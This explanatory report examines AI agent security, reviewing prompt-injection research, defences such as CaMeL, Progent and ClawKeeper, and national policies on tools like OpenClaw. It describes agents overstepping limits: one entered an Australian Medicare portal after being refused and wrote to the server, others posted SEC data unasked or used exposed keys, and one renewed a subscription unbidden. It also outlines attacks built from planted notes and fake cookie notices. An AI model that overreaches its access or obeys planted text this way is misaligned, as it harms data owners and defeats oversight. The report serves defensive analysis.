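The Pentagon's practice is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep agents away from sensitive tasks. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write that advice while the department was encouraging 3 million people to build agents for restricted data. One possible defence is that GenAI.mil runs in a protected environment and people review the output. The agencies also address a broad audience, including companies with much weaker security than the Pentagon's. But their advice also concerns the task itself, and attacking another country's network is not low-risk.

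Brandon Pugh, the army's principal cyber adviser, made the opposing argument in October, saying that enemies will use the technology whatever the rules, so defenders must stay ahead of them. This is a good reason to use agents to spot intruders, where a slow defender may lose, but a weaker reason to let an agent combine personnel files to save an hour of staff work.

GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports Australian advice to give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. Eubank describes a similar approach in his command. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals stricter advice in August, after an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. The directorate again told people to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

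### A contractor's agent on NIPRNet

In the closest military parallel to a bank employee installing OpenClaw, an Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. WIRED reported the case on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources. The contractor gave the agent their own login, which had administrator rights. The agent ran for about two months before anyone identified it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*.

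The agent appears to have sent the contractor's passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. The system held restricted but unclassified information, and WIRED found no sign that hackers had got into a classified network. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, but did not say who had carried it out. The Pentagon declined to comment. IBTimes UK and The Vanguard USA both rely on WIRED, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

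If the account is right, it is another example of aggregation. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that unclassified details can reveal classified information when combined, and a network map is a collection of such details. He also pointed out that harmful code could cross the air gap because the military often tests software on NIPRNet before moving it to classified networks. Code written by a misled agent could behave normally in the test and then do harm on SIPRNet.

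### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that it had not been given access to. No outsider is known to have misled it. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

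OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. The agent had also created a small test file on the server and read it back, so it could write to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. Defence minister Richard Marles said the portal held combined statistics and no individual records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

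| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness exists |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

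OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own security team had documented it. The government didn't notice the email until the next day. Some of the delay is understandable, because OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, but the wait after its team documented the breach is harder to defend. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

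The assurance about patient records rests largely on OpenAI's own review, and when the government announced the breach, its forensic investigation was still under way. Officials said the agent's access to three other government sites was authorised and limited to public information, but Information Age reports that the agent also tried and failed to reach the health institute's non-public data. Both accounts can be true if officials counted only what the agent obtained.

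The portal denied the agent's request for data, and the agent found another way in because it was trying to answer a question. An agent that a government runs inside a ministry might try to get around a need-to-know restriction for the same reason. The portal was open to the internet, so the case does not show how secure a classified network would be.

### US government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The agents had gathered public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to SEC data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. But the agents then posted some of the SEC information elsewhere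 on the internet without being asked. This was harmless because the information was public, but doing the same with controlled unclassified information (CUI) would have caused a leak.

Agents also found and used access keys meant for software developers, but obtained only public data with them. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, places the keys at the Department of Education. *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, a Bulgarian article citing the German newspaper Bild, places the use of exposed credentials at the Census Bureau. One of the two articles may conflate separate incidents.

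Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI models, found that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of effects on its website or databases. Transluce also found unexpected activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

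Agents can also put false entries into government records without bypassing any access control. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* reports that Anthropic had a model fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy didn't work, so the model went to the real State Department site. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. It processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

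## Technical protections and how well they work

Some protections are meant to stop an agent from following a planted instruction, either by training its model to refuse or by filtering what the model reads. Others are designed on the assumption that an agent will eventually follow one, and they limit the harm it can do. These limits have worked better in tests, but they often prevent the agent from doing useful work too.

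### Training and filters

Besides training models to prioritize the user's instructions, developers can mark outside text with special characters or repeat the user's request after every tool result. They can also use a filter, which is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks a letter or web page before the agent reads it and blocks or deletes anything suspicious. A bank can add a filter without rebuilding its agent.

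Developers usually tested these defences on a fixed set of attacks, and most reported that almost none of the attacks succeeded. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They also mention a detector that scored perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of the attacks in another collection.

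Nasr's team had advantages that a thief writing to a bank would lack, such as full knowledge of each defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a more realistic attacker, who had few tries and learned only whether each attack had worked. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt them. Five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, but only one of them, Progent, also held against the adapted ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, so a current model behind the same filter would probably do better.

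Filters also block harmless text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow an outside instruction, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. PIGuard and another filter could not distinguish these instructions from attacks, and the agent completed almost none of the tasks. A bank would have the same problem, because customers usually write to ask the bank to do something.

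A filter can still stop a thief who sends the same well-known message to thousands of companies, but it checks only what the agent reads. Xu and Chen (2026) point out in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* that many defences protect a single part of an agent, while an attack can start in a letter, continue in a tool call and end up in saved memory.

### Smaller permissions

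Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, Nadia's agent would have its own account, which could open invoices but not the payroll. The logs would then also show which actions were the agent's.

Permission to use a whole system can let an agent take actions that its task doesn't call for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent renews the subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to make that contract. OpenAI therefore recommends tying permission to the task, with short-lived credentials that each work for one system and one kind of action.

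A credential that expires after 15 minutes is useless to a thief who tries it the next day, but it doesn't protect against an instruction that misleads the agent during those 15 minutes. To shut down an agent, a bank has to both stop it and cancel its credentials. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent doesn't cancel the credentials it already has, and that cancelling them doesn't stop work that is under way.

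OpenClaw's sandbox stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm. But a sandboxed agent with a connected mailbox can still email a customer list to a thief, because the mail service is outside the sandbox and the agent has permission to use it.

A list of permitted recipients could stop that email, but it fails if an attacker can receive data through any entry on it. EchoLeak got data out through a Microsoft service on the approved list. In Nadia's case, the thief might be a real supplier who belongs on the list.

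OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how much any of these controls helps, but figures exist for Progent, a program that automates least privilege. Before each tool call, Progent checks the tool and the details of the request against a set of rules, which might allow payments only to certain accounts. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them during the task.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three parts of AgentDojo. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and also wrote one meant to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action.

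| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded: office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed: banking | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Tasks completed: Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Tasks completed: office work | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |

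In the banking tasks, Progent stopped most attacks, and the agent completed almost as much work as it did without Progent. In the Slack and office tasks, the agent completed only about half as much as it did without Progent. The protected runs also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, so a bank would pay more and wait longer.

The adapted attack is weak evidence because the researchers wrote only one version, by hand. They suggest that its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow it. They also work for LaunchSafe, a firm that builds security tools on the same approach as Progent. *AutoDojo* is better evidence because it comes from university researchers and its attacker could keep trying.

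### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for designing agents while nobody can reliably detect prompt injection. In one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers changes to files and records.

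A mail assistant normally has all three properties. Meta describes three ways to remove one, and each would make Nadia's agent less useful.

| What the agent gives up | How | What Nadia loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with new suppliers and with anyone else who isn't on the list |
| Private data | It works without her inbox and files | Replies that depend on an invoice or an earlier email |
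| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or she approves each draft | Replies sent while she is busy with something else |

Having the user approve drafts probably limits the agent's usefulness the least, because the agent can still search the files and write the text. Trusting certain senders is riskier than it looks, because a thief may have taken over a supplier's mailbox, or the supplier's own agent may be passing on a worm.

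An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent uses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Nadia's agent could look up shipping rates on the web, disconnect, and then compare them with her contracts.

Counting properties per session can miss an attack if the agent keeps memory between sessions. A sentence that an attacker plants in memory on Monday can return on Tuesday, in a session that seems to have no untrusted input. To apply the rule properly, a company would have to treat that memory as untrusted too.

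Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that reads only trusted files can still publish a customer's record by accident. Meta gives no test results, so the case for the rule rests on its reasoning, which is as sound as the trifecta's when the risk is theft of private data.

### CaMeL: labels on data

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti, who had led the work on AgentDojo, published CaMeL with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. CaMeL uses information-flow control, in which labels record where data came from and who may read it. A fixed program checks the labels before the agent acts. Unlike the Bell–LaPadula rules, which label files and programs, CaMeL labels each value separately, so one outside email doesn't restrict everything the agent writes afterwards.

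Suppose Nadia tells her agent: "Send Holm Timber the invoice it asked for in its last email."

1. A planner model reads Nadia's request but never the email. It writes a short program: get the latest email from Holm Timber, find out which document it asks for, fetch that document, and send it to the address in Nadia's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, runs this program line by line.
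3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value, such as "invoice 2207".
4. The interpreter labels the value as coming from Holm Timber's email, and anything computed from it gets the same label. The invoice has a label with the names of those who may read it.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might be that a document can go only to people who may read it. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks Nadia.

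Suppose the email contains an instruction from a thief asking for the salary list. The planner never receives that instruction, so it can't add an action to the plan. The instruction may still cause the quarantined model to return "salary list" instead of the invoice number, and the interpreter would then fetch the wrong file. But the salary list's label doesn't include Holm Timber as a permitted recipient, so the interpreter doesn't send the file.

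Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, where the protected agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. None of the attacks that CaMeL aims to prevent succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent.

Most of this protection seems to come from keeping the planner away from outside text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a similar system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All 105 attacks failed against both, even without the rules normally enforced in step 5. This suggests that AgentDojo's attacks rarely test the rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well a company's own rules would work.

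### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

AgentDojo also suits CaMeL's design. For example, paying a bill from a named file always takes the same two steps, so a planner can write them down without seeing the bill. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 of *AgentDyn*'s tasks do, and CaMeL completed far fewer of them than of AgentDojo's. Progent also became much less useful on *AgentDyn*, because accurate rules are harder to write when the agent has many tools.

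Requests that leave the choice of action to outside text are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues found much higher attack success rates when the user told the agent, in effect, to do whatever a message said. If Nadia writes "pay invoice 2207" instead of "deal with this email", a planner has more information about what she wants, and a thief has less influence over what the agent does. She doesn't need to buy any software to do this, but she does have to read the email first.

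*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The average plan had 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) when given a single attempt. The single-attempt figure matters more to a bank, which can't make a payment five times and keep the best result.

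The screen version also remained vulnerable. When the researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The plan already allowed the agent to close a cookie notice, so the attack didn't need to add an action. Foerster and colleagues left out the rules on labels because a click at a given point on the screen can't be interpreted without knowing what is there. They tried two other checks, and attacks got past both.

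### What labels cannot cover

CaMeL controls an agent's actions, so it doesn't stop the agent from writing false statements. A planted sentence might make the agent tell Nadia that a supplier is reliable when it isn't. CaMeL's stated aims exclude such attacks.

Secrets can also leak through an agent's choice of action. If a plan sends an email only when a private file contains a certain word, an outsider who receives the email can tell that the file contains the word, even though the email doesn't include it. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, doesn't cover leaks of this kind.

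CaMeL and FIDES both depend on correct labels. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's message into it, the planner treats the stranger's words as the user's own. In FIDES, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

A forged bill could also get past CaMeL, because the agent's plan includes taking the account number from the bill. A rule could require the number to match one used in an earlier payment, but then a person would have to approve each new supplier.

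### Human approval

The Rule of Two and CaMeL both rely on human approval when their restrictions would block a useful action. But people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Suppose Nadia's agent asks for approval 60 times a day, and one request in 6,000 results from a planted instruction. She would see a harmful request about once every 100 working days. Reviewing requests for ten seconds each would take her ten minutes a day, and she would soon expect every request to be safe.

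Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings, and Narisetty and colleagues expect approval fatigue, but neither measured how often this happens. The best evidence comes from a 2013 study of millions of web browser warnings, in which Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of encryption warnings but only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. People therefore heed some warnings, perhaps the ones that are clearer or less often wrong. They might treat an agent's requests for approval more like the encryption warnings, because nearly all of the requests are harmless.

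OpenAI recommends that approval requests show what the action would do, which data it affects and where the data would go. "Send salaries.xlsx to an address outside the company?" is a better question than "Allow the agent to use email?" Companies can also require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. But approving an email controls only that email, so if the agent has already read the salary list, the data could still leave by another route, such as a link preview.

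Some attacks can get past both a filter and a human reviewer. If the filter misses 20% of attacks and the reviewer approves half of those, 10% of all attacks get through. The reviewer might approve more than half, because text that passes the filter by resembling a normal business request will often look normal to a person too.

Requiring too many approvals can also make security worse. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push staff towards tools with less oversight. For example, a bank employee could install OpenClaw on their phone without approval.

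### Defences built for OpenClaw

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, by Li and colleagues, lists 30 alternatives to OpenClaw, some with tighter limits. For example, NanoClaw runs inside a container (a kind of sandbox), and Autobot uses the operating system's own sandboxing. The paper recommends design principles but doesn't test them. A project's own description is also weak evidence that its sandbox works.

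*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests three layers of protection for OpenClaw. The simplest is a skill containing written safety rules, but the model may not follow them and an attacker may get the agent to delete them. The second is a plugin that adds fixed checks. For example, it stores fingerprints of OpenClaw's configuration files and raises an alarm if someone changes the files. The third is a watcher, a separate copy of OpenClaw that monitors the first and can pause it to ask the user for confirmation.

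The researchers wrote 140 attacks, 20 for each of seven threats, and ran them on OpenClaw with the model GLM-5. Two people judged whether each defence had stopped the attack without disrupting legitimate functions. The researchers also tested seven rival tools, none of which covered more than three of the threats.

| Threat | Stopped by ClawKeeper | Stopped by the best rival | Rivals tested |
|---|---|---|---|
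| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% | 3 |
| Leaked credentials and private data | 85% | 70% | 3 |
| Actions beyond the agent's permissions | 85% | 60% | 2 |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% | 1 |
| Changes to configuration files | 90% | 65% | 2 |
| Weak settings and known flaws | 85% | 65% | 3 |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% | 2 |

Liu and colleagues designed both ClawKeeper and its test, so the test attacks may resemble the ones they had in mind when they built the defence. An independent test would probably show a smaller lead. The samples are also small. A score of 90% means ClawKeeper stopped 18 of 20 attacks, which is consistent with a true rate from about 70% to 99%.

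ClawKeeper was tested on 140 attacks, all fixed in advance. PIGuard's score fell sharply when an attacker could adapt. ClawKeeper's could too, because its watcher is a language model that reads the same session as the agent and may be vulnerable to the same planted text. Because every test case was an attack, the scores also don't measure how often ClawKeeper would interrupt ordinary work.

On the user's computer, the watcher takes about as much computing power as a second copy of OpenClaw. A company can instead run one watcher on a server for many agents, but then each agent's conversations and tool calls go to that server, and an attacker who broke into it could read them all.

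### Protections compared

The percentages in this table come from different tests, with different models and attackers, so they don't rank the protections.

| Protection | Harm it reduces | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Planted instructions | Adapted attacks beat most of twelve defences over 90% of the time; PIGuard let through 28% in *AutoDojo* | Some filters block nearly all useful work when tasks include outside instructions |
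| Separate accounts, permitted recipients, short-lived credentials | Theft and damage beyond the task | None reported by OpenAI | Setup and upkeep; blocked exceptions |
| Sandbox | Damage to the computer; lasting changes to the agent | Stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm completely | No access to files outside it; connected mail stays exposed |
| Progent | Actions the task doesn't need | Successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2% on average | Completed tasks fell from 45% to 27%; 15 times as many model calls |
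| Rule of Two | Theft and damage through planted instructions | None reported by Meta | One of three abilities, or the freedom to work alone |
| CaMeL | Actions added by planted text; forbidden data transfers | No successful attacks of the kind it covers on AgentDojo | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 77%, and much further in *AgentDyn* |
| CaMeL for screens | Actions added by planted text | Rules them out by design, but fake notices still worked | 28% of tasks completed in one attempt, out of those an unprotected agent could do |
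| Human approval | Actions that are hard to reverse | No measurement for agents | Staff time and approval fatigue |
| ClawKeeper | Seven threats to OpenClaw | Stopped 85–90% of attacks in its developers' own test | A second agent, which sees everything the first one does |

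## Bans, prior approval and supervised use

No protection tested so far reliably stops planted instructions while leaving an agent fully useful. Banks, ministries and companies have therefore had to decide whether their staff may use agents like OpenClaw. They can ban the software, require approval before anyone installs it, or allow it under supervision, with limits on what it can access. China's notices of March 2026 included bans and approval rules.

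### Who forbade what

The South Korean companies Naver (search), Kakao (messaging) and Danggeun (second-hand sales) banned OpenClaw over its security flaws, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*. These bans are company policy, so they bind only the firms' own staff. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, and it contradicts itself. It mentions incidents of data exposure but then states that the underlying article reported no actual harm, so the bans were probably precautions.

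The Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February 2026, a month before the Chinese notices. The warning was not legally binding, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to secure the personal data they handle. If a Dutch company's agent leaked customer records because of poor security, the authority could fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if nobody there had read the warning.

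In China, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published guidelines on 22 March. They advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a separate device, a virtual machine or an isolated container, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). They also advised against running it with administrator rights or on everyday work computers. For an office worker, this is close to the bans in the stricter notices, but it is only a recommendation. The two organisations also included guidance for companies, developers and cloud providers, and asked cloud providers to assess their security and strengthen basic server protection.

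Seven weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents in general. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines aim to both promote and control agents, and that they list 19 uses. These include banking, e-government and healthcare, according to a University of Hong Kong note, *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a separate subject of regulation.

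The agencies made safety a minimum requirement and called for tools that detect, block and reverse an agent's forbidden actions, according to a machine translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. They also supported mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. Finance isn't named, but the list only gives examples. The guidelines are government policy, not law, so they will probably affect banks mainly through later standards and rules. A law may follow, since the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

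Singapore also chose guidance. In its case study of 14 May, IMDA wrote that the aim is "not to avoid" autonomous agents but to use them with clear limits. However, it advised against using OpenClaw's open-source version in critical systems or systems that handle sensitive data, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, repeated this advice two weeks later. Most of a bank's important systems hold customer data, so a bank that followed the advice would keep OpenClaw out of nearly all of them, which in practice brings Singapore's position closer to the Korean bans.

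| Measure | Whom it addresses | What it forbids or allows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, Kakao and Danggeun | Their own staff | No OpenClaw | Company policy |
| Dutch warning, 12 February | The public and organisations | Forbids nothing by itself | Warning, backed by data protection law |
| Chinese guidelines, 22 March | Individuals, companies, cloud providers, developers | Isolated machines only; no everyday work computers; no sensitive personal data | Guidance |
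| Chinese guidelines, 8 May | Government bodies and industry | Encourage 19 uses of agents, with safety as a minimum requirement | Government policy |
| Singapore's case study and advisory, May | Individuals and organisations | Supervised use, but not in critical systems or with sensitive data | Guidance |

### What supervision involves

IMDA recommends letting an agent do low-risk work alone and having a person approve payments, the deletion of critical data, and messages sent on the organisation's behalf. Software outside the agent should enforce the approval, because a model can lose track of a written rule, as Summer Yue's did when it deleted her email. A company should test this check before relying on it, for example by asking the agent to clean up a folder and seeing whether it shows a preview and waits for approval.

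IMDA also advises companies to keep real passwords away from the agent. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, which a separate program replaces with a password from a secure store. A thief who gets the agent to reveal its credentials receives only the placeholder, but may still be able to misuse the agent while it is connected.

China's CNCERT accepted containers and virtual machines if users isolate them properly, but Singapore's IMDA warns that they may not be enough without further safeguards, such as limits on outgoing connections.

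Some organisations run OpenClaw this way. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes how one of the university's units gives OpenClaw sandboxed workspaces to make up for its single-user design. IMDA drew on the experience of companies including Microsoft, Grab and Tencent. Their practical knowledge is useful, but Tencent offers OpenClaw installation, so it has a commercial reason to prefer supervised use to a ban.

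### The case for a ban

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a bank that allows agents has to expect that a planted instruction will eventually work, and supervision may not catch it. IMDA describes an attack that uses two planted notes. One tells the agent to collect all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and the other tells it to export any such collection to an external backup. Each note looks like sensible office practice, but an agent that follows both sends the bank's data to the attacker.

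Opponents of a ban can reply that banks still use email and limit the damage from fraudulent messages, even though nobody has found a complete fix for them. In IMDA's example, a rule that blocks unknown outside addresses would stop the export even if both notes were in the agent's memory. This argument is good for an agent with few permissions, but weaker for one that must regularly write to unknown addresses.

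Unapproved agents are also hard to find. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* warns that they can gain access to keys and internal code before a security team has any oversight. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that agents are popular with developers and IT workers, who often have wider access than other staff. A ban simplifies the search because any trace of OpenClaw on the network is a violation, so nobody has to check which copies are approved. However, it also gives employees a reason to hide their agents, for example by moving them to a private server.

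The strongest argument for a ban is that a bank can't take back a leaked secret. It can replace a password but not a customer's date of birth or salary history. A bank can lift a ban later, but imposing one after a leak won't recover the data. This argument applies only to data the agent can reach, and an agent that formats public market reports has little to leak. The argument therefore supports keeping agents away from customer records more than keeping them out of the bank.

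### The case against a ban

Adversa AI, a security firm, argues that banning OpenClaw is only a temporary fix because staff will next install NemoClaw, NanoClaw or some future tool. It also says that an agent may have access to company data for days or weeks before the security team discovers it. Adversa AI sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if companies supervise agents instead of banning them.

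Instead of banning agents by name, a bank could ban any agent that has the whole lethal trifecta. But that would also cover many products the bank has already approved. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* describes OpenClaw's functions as ubiquitous by the time of that release, and EchoLeak showed that Microsoft's Copilot could leak data without OpenClaw's powers to run commands or send email.

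Supporters of a ban can answer that an approved product at least comes with a contract and a supplier who can fix it centrally. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, while every owner of OpenClaw has to install each fix. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make an approved product safe. CSA tells organisations to check for themselves whether variants such as NemoClaw meet their security needs.

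A ban also prevents useful work. IMDA mentions agents that answer customer enquiries, compile reports from internal data and test code. In-house agents could do much of this, so the loss is smaller than the full value of OpenClaw, but staff may have to wait months for a replacement. The loss is hard to estimate because few companies have published independent measurements of the time such agents save.

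Much of the dispute is about how many people would break a ban and how much safer supervision makes an agent. Suppose 1,000 employees want an agent. Under a ban, a share s of them secretly install one with full access, and each secret agent has a 2% chance of a serious leak per year. The bank can then expect 1,000 × s × 0.02 = 20s leaks a year. Under supervision, all 1,000 use an approved agent with a 0.2% chance each, which gives an expected 2 leaks a year. The ban is therefore safer only if fewer than 10% of these employees break it.

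If supervision reduced the risk per agent to 0.05%, the ban would be safer only if fewer than 2.5% broke it. These numbers are invented, and the example also assumes that nobody installs a secret agent once one is approved, which favours supervision. A bank could replace some of the guesses by counting secret installations before and after it introduces a ban. Muncaster (2026) likewise advises companies to find out where staff are using agents, whatever limits they then set.

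### Political control and domestic suppliers

China's restrictions may also serve political control or help Chinese suppliers. Geopolitechs points out that Chinese AI rules have focused on registering models and moderating content. An employee could get around those rules by connecting OpenClaw to a foreign model. The state can more easily supervise a Chinese company's product. The May guidelines name media and public security among the fields for mandatory standards, which suggests that the government is worried about more than stolen bank records.

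The evidence on suppliers is also suggestive. About two weeks before the May guidelines, Beijing blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which develops general-purpose agents. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had meanwhile joined OpenAI, an American company.

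In June, CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, and the security company 360 published *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), which promotes agents that companies run privately and includes examples from finance and government. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, had called configuring OpenClaw "an extremely difficult task for common people", according to *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026). He was probably right, but his company stands to gain if worried customers buy help or another product.

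The subsidies from Shenzhen and Hefei suggest that the central government was not running a general campaign against OpenClaw, which would have hurt the projects those cities were paying for and Chinese firms such as Tencent. But Chinese cities compete for investment and often act in their own interests, so their subsidies are weak evidence of what the central government wanted.

The May guidelines are better evidence that Beijing wants agents in wide use, because central agencies issued them. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), from the Chongqing Municipal People's Government, also aims for more than 90% uptake of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2030. Official support for agents doesn't rule out favouritism, since a government could promote them in general while keeping OpenClaw out of state offices, which would leave that market to Chinese products.

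The Dutch warning, the Korean bans and Singapore's advice show that institutions outside China's political system reached similar conclusions about the software. Security concerns are therefore enough to explain the notices, even if they weren't the only motive. The comparison is imperfect because Naver develops its own AI models and may also prefer that its staff not use a rival's.

The claim that the notices protect domestic suppliers is plausible but so far rests on circumstantial evidence. A better test would be whether Chinese state banks apply the same restrictions to a Chinese agent with the same access, but the notices are private, so outsiders can't check.

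### What changed with OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 at the end of August 2026. According to the announcement, they had previously published 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. A bank that took a week to check each release before approving it would always have been behind. Version 2.0 came after a gap of nearly seven weeks and contained about half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted, so checking it would have been a much larger job.

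The new version is also easier to install. It looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, keys and models already on the computer, and the user can finish the setup by talking to the agent. In March, Qi reported that even people with programming skills often found installation difficult. ISACA's *Agentic AI Evolution and the Security Claw* argues that this difficulty used to naturally limit adoption. With easier installation, more employees will probably try OpenClaw without permission.

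Teams can now work with the same agent in shared sessions, and a colleague can take over a task with its context intact. This fits poorly with a bank's internal divisions, because if an agent has read a customer's file for one employee, a colleague who joins the session may learn what was in it.

OpenClaw's security controls did improve. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) reports clearer limits on who can trigger the agent, what it can access and where it can send credentials. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a standard sandbox that has no network access and can't change its own system files. If the user requires a sandbox but hasn't set one up, the command fails instead of running on the unprotected computer.

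But OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default, and the agent still runs commands on the host computer without requiring approval. A bank's IT department can change these settings and check them with two built-in commands. An employee who installs OpenClaw secretly will probably keep the defaults, so the improvements help least with these hidden installations.

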